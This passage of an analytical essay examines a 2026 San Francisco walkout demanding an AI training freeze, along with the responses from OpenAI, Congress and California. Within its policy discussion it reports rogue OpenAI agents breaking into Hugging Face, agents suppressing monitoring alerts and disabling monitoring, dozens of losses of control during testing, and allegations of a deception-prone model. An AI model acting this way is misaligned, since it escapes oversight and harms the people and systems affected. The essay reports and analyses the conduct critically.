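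Access to officials may matter as much as money. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. Altman was asking for something close to what the protesters wanted, but unlike them, he could ask the White House in person.

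The obvious reply is that the United States already has an elected government that can regulate AI companies, and that it did so in 2026. On June 12, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline for several weeks to comply, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set up federal oversight of advanced models.

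The companies are subject to the law, and the June order shows that officials can stop a model within days when they want to. But the officials acted under export controls, which exist to keep technology away from foreigners and were not a public decision about how much risk Americans should accept. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by the time of the rally, and a draft executive order on how developers should regulate themselves had stalled by late August. The sign is most convincing as a complaint about this gap, though part of the blame belongs to Congress, whose members the protesters did elect.

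### Whether these reasons support a freeze

Of the protesters' four reasons, the fear of losing control most directly supports a halt in training new models, since each new model could be the one that people cannot stop.

A halt to new models would not by itself reduce the water that existing data centers use. They would still run existing models for customers, and if more people used ChatGPT during the freeze, their water use could rise. A town with a water shortage can act more quickly by refusing a permit, requiring data centers to use treated wastewater or charging more for water on hot days. State regulators can make data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need. These measures don't depend on Congress, and they would still be necessary if every company stopped training new models.

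A freeze would partly protect jobs. Employers are still learning to use existing models, so they would continue to replace some workers. But a freeze would give schools, workers and governments time to adjust to those models before more capable ones arrived. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists about catastrophe agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, and this is also true of the job market. Help for graduates who cannot find a first job would reach them sooner than a freeze, but it would not delay the next model.

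A freeze until Congress has made rules would move the decision from unelected executives to elected politicians, which is the change demanded on the sign. It would also give the companies more reason to spend money on those politicians. Limits on campaign spending and more openness about what the companies are training would address the complaint about unelected power more directly, and could come with or without a freeze.

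Some critics of the industry think the four messages undermine one another. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives get rich. The walkout's organisers evidently disagreed, and they had some reason to. Axios noted that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before most of them had heard of p(doom), so a movement focused only on extinction would have started with far fewer people.

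If a company promised to cool its next data center without drinking water and to pay for its own power plant, a climate group could reasonably accept and stop protesting, but the offer would not address the fears of a protester who thinks the AI model running there might kill everyone.

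## How OpenAI, politicians and critics responded

It is unclear whether OpenAI responded to the rally. No public statement from the company about it has been found, though that does not mean it refused to comment. OpenAI had rarely engaged with earlier protesters. It did not respond to KQED's request for comment on the PauseAI protest of May 2024. In 2026 it did not immediately answer a request about the Stop the AI Race march in March, and it reportedly declined to comment on the one in July.

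Between late July and early November, OpenAI's leaders publicly argued for slower AI development and federal safety rules.

### How OpenAI proposed to slow down

OpenAI changed its position soon after the break-in at Hugging Face. It disclosed its agents' role on July 21, and on July 29 Sam Altman told people on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In an interview with Axios (2026) on September 3, Altman said he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" from then on. But at a preview of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, he also told important customers that the model would probably be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters".

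His colleagues went further in the following days. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who understood the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI then asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and an evaluation that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The rules would depend on what a model can do, whereas the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill depends on the computing power used to train it.

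At a staff meeting, Altman also discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. This is close to the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants, though being open to a pause is much less than promising one. Siddiqui also noted that rivals might be hard to persuade.

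Altman explained his position most fully on September 14, in the posts from which Irreplaceable took its quotation about losing control of the future to AI. He agreed with the protesters that this could happen and would be very bad, but wrote that pacing AI development does not mean stopping it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting.

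The main change he announced was that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". In industries such as nuclear power, a safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Altman said the industry's older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI, so a check before release would have come too late to stop them.

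A safety case is harder to write for a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. The case would have to rest largely on containment, meaning that staff would notice if the model was dangerous and could keep it from getting out. OpenAI failed at both in July. The new rule also depends on the company's own forecast, so a model that proved more capable than expected might have begun training without a safety case.

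Altman's rule differs from a freeze mainly in who decides whether training can start. OpenAI writes the safety case and can begin training once it finds its own argument convincing, while a freeze would make it wait for Congress however good the argument was. A law requiring outside audits would narrow this difference. On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), it was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind.

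Six days earlier, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had written to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour, and that changes by the company had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception (Blumenthal, 2026). If those reports are right, OpenAI's voluntary promises deserve some distrust, but its support for a legal requirement is worth more, because a company can't quietly narrow an audit that the law prescribes.

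### The plan after the election

Two days before the November 3 elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI had prepared a larger campaign for the weeks after the vote. Lehane told them that OpenAI would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits", by which he meant mandatory safeguards that keep people in control of the most powerful systems. His team had been collecting proposals since August, well before the walkout, and nothing suggests that the rally changed that work.

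The plan covers much the same ground as the three aims that Irreplaceable had published in August, a say, a stake and a slowdown.

| Aim | Irreplaceable | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A say | Ordinary Americans decide how and where people use AI | State laws give residents a say in how companies build data centers and what the community receives |
| A stake | An economy that works for everyone, not only for the AI industry | Support for workers during disruption, wider access to training, easier ways to start a business |
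| A slowdown | A freeze until the public and Congress have set rules | Mandatory safeguards and "speed limits" while development continues |

OpenAI offered "community compacts", which might help residents who are worried about water or electricity bills. Lehane said that communities should hold companies accountable so that they "really and truly get a transformative benefit". The proposal would give communities a say over the data center, but not over the model that OpenAI will train inside it. The company also wanted to rename data centers "AI compute campuses".

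OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want rules. A law would slow its rivals too, and large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because it was short of computing power, so a slower pace may have cost it less than usual. These motives don't make the proposals bad, but protesters should judge them by what OpenAI would have to give up, for example by whether the company ever delays a profitable model because its safety case has failed.

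### Congress and President Trump

No member of Congress is known to have replied directly to the walkout either. The timing was poor, since the election was two weeks away and the post-election session did not open until November 9. The most sympathetic members, such as Sanders and Casar, had already introduced their bill in September.

In mid-September, days after the insiders' warnings, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that Congress was also divided on what to do. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. The talks suited the company because they were about safety rules and did not involve halting development.

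In September, before the rally, President Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* that he now said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*.

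The two November statements are compatible if by guardrails Trump meant narrow or voluntary measures. Either way, he seems unlikely to accept a freeze. A national halt would almost certainly fail his condition about China, and he could veto it. Congress would then need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump's term runs until January 2029. The demand for a freeze now does not take account of this obstacle, unlike Irreplaceable's August plan, which was slow but left federal legislation to a new President.

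VandeHei and Allen expected Washington to become harsher towards AI companies after the elections, because the Democrats were likely to win the House. A hostile House can hold hearings and demand documents even when the President would veto its bills. Lehane predicted that AI would be "*the* issue in 2028", so OpenAI and Irreplaceable were preparing for the same presidential campaign. Lehane also thought candidates would need to offer voters more than "AI bad". That is a fair warning to the movement, because its main demand doesn't yet specify what has to stop.

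### California's lawsuit

The strongest official action against OpenAI in these weeks came on November 16, when California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the business it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, almost three weeks before the rally, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The rally therefore did not prompt the investigation, which *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) traces to the attack on Hugging Face.

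In one of his two legal claims, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. His most specific evidence is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. For a protester who fears loss of control, the incident figures are better evidence than the sentence from Altman on the walkout page, because they describe what has already happened.

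The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. California cities and counties made the same kind of claim against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But lead paint had already poisoned children, and the Hugging Face attack did much less damage. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and that other models and applications open to its customers were unaffected. To win, Bonta will probably have to persuade the court that the risk of a worse attack is itself a nuisance.

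The possible fine is very uncertain. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 54 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe

54 × $2,500 × 2 = $270,000,

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person who was misled, however. With a million misled users, the same formula gives $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

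A court order may matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the practices he considers unlawful, which could change how the company tests its models. The order would bind only OpenAI, making it far narrower than the industry-wide halt that walkout participants demanded, but it would not need approval from Congress or the President. Irreplaceable's sister organisation apparently saw the same advantage, because its own November lawsuit against five AI companies relies on the same competition law.

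OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI had also said in August that it was isolating its test environments better and restricting their internet access.

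This is a reasonable defence against the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless, though it doesn't explain why the company disclosed only a third of the incidents. It is a weak answer to the protesters, who want industry-wide rules, because a problem shared by every leading company is a reason to have such rules.

### The charge that the protests are manufactured

Some conservative critics dismissed the AI protests as small and staged. The clearest example is Leslie Eastman's September post on the blog Legal Insurrection about the Stop the AI Race march, held on the last day of the Dreamforce conference. Torrez had estimated that about two dozen people marched. Eastman compared the marchers' warnings to earlier episodes of "mass hysteria" on the left, and argued that their "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" suggested "something other than a grassroots movement". Welborn (2026)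 republished part of the post as *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*.

Eastman was right about the march's size. The column quotes a New York Post report that a few dozen people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, compared with more than 40,000 attendees at the Dreamforce conference. The comparison is unfair, since most people attend Dreamforce for work, but the October 20 rally was also tiny.

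The evidence that the protest was manufactured is much weaker. A few dozen printed T-shirts cost a few hundred dollars, which the marchers could have paid themselves, and almost every successful campaign agrees on its message in advance. The small turnout also counts against the charge, since a wealthy backer trying to fake a popular movement would presumably have hired or bused in more than two dozen people. The activists did not invent the rogue agents they were warning about either, since OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack in July.

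A more careful version of the charge is that professional organisers and wealthy donors, not ordinary people, are behind the movement. Part of this is true of the October walkout, and the organisers did not hide it. Experienced campaigners founded Irreplaceable, which, KQED reports, set out to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and bring about federal legislation. By mid-October its website had a careers page, so the group probably had paid staff or planned to hire some. National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the other partners are established organisations with their own budgets. None of this makes the anger fake, since unions and churches have long organised protests and paid organisers can't make people attend.

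Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training the most powerful models. But PauseAI was not a listed partner of the October 20 walkout, so its funding doesn't show who paid for the event. It remains unclear who funds Irreplaceable. The group could answer the critics by publishing a list of its major donors, and it has a particular reason to do so because it complains about AI companies' political spending.

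### Why polls and crowds differ

Two national polls from spring and autumn 2025 suggest that far more people want to slow AI down than join protests. Both polls preceded the Hugging Face attack and the insiders' warnings, so they may understate public concern in October 2026.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025. Asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules.

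The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults about superhuman AI between September 29 and October 5, 2025. 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while only 5% wanted it as fast as possible. Random sampling error would be only about two percentage points. The wording matters more, because the institute campaigns against superintelligence and few people will reject the word "safe". Gallup's result is more convincing because its question mentioned a downside.

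If San Francisco's roughly 700,000 adults shared the views of the institute's national sample, about 450,000 of them would have wanted to hold back superhuman AI. The rally drew about one in 19,000 of those people.

The gap between support in polls and attendance at the rally has ordinary explanations. Answering a poll takes a few seconds, while attending a rally on a Tuesday can cost a few hours' pay. People who stayed at home would also get the benefits of a freeze, and one more person at the rally would hardly make a freeze more likely. Many people who want AI to slow down care more about their rent or health insurance, which a poll about AI alone cannot measure. Others will not have heard of the event.

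The polls also measured support for something milder than the walkout's demand. A person can want safety rules even if they slow progress and still oppose stopping all development until Congress acts, especially if China continues. The 80% in Gallup's survey would include people content with audits and safety cases, and Altman could have given the same answer they did.
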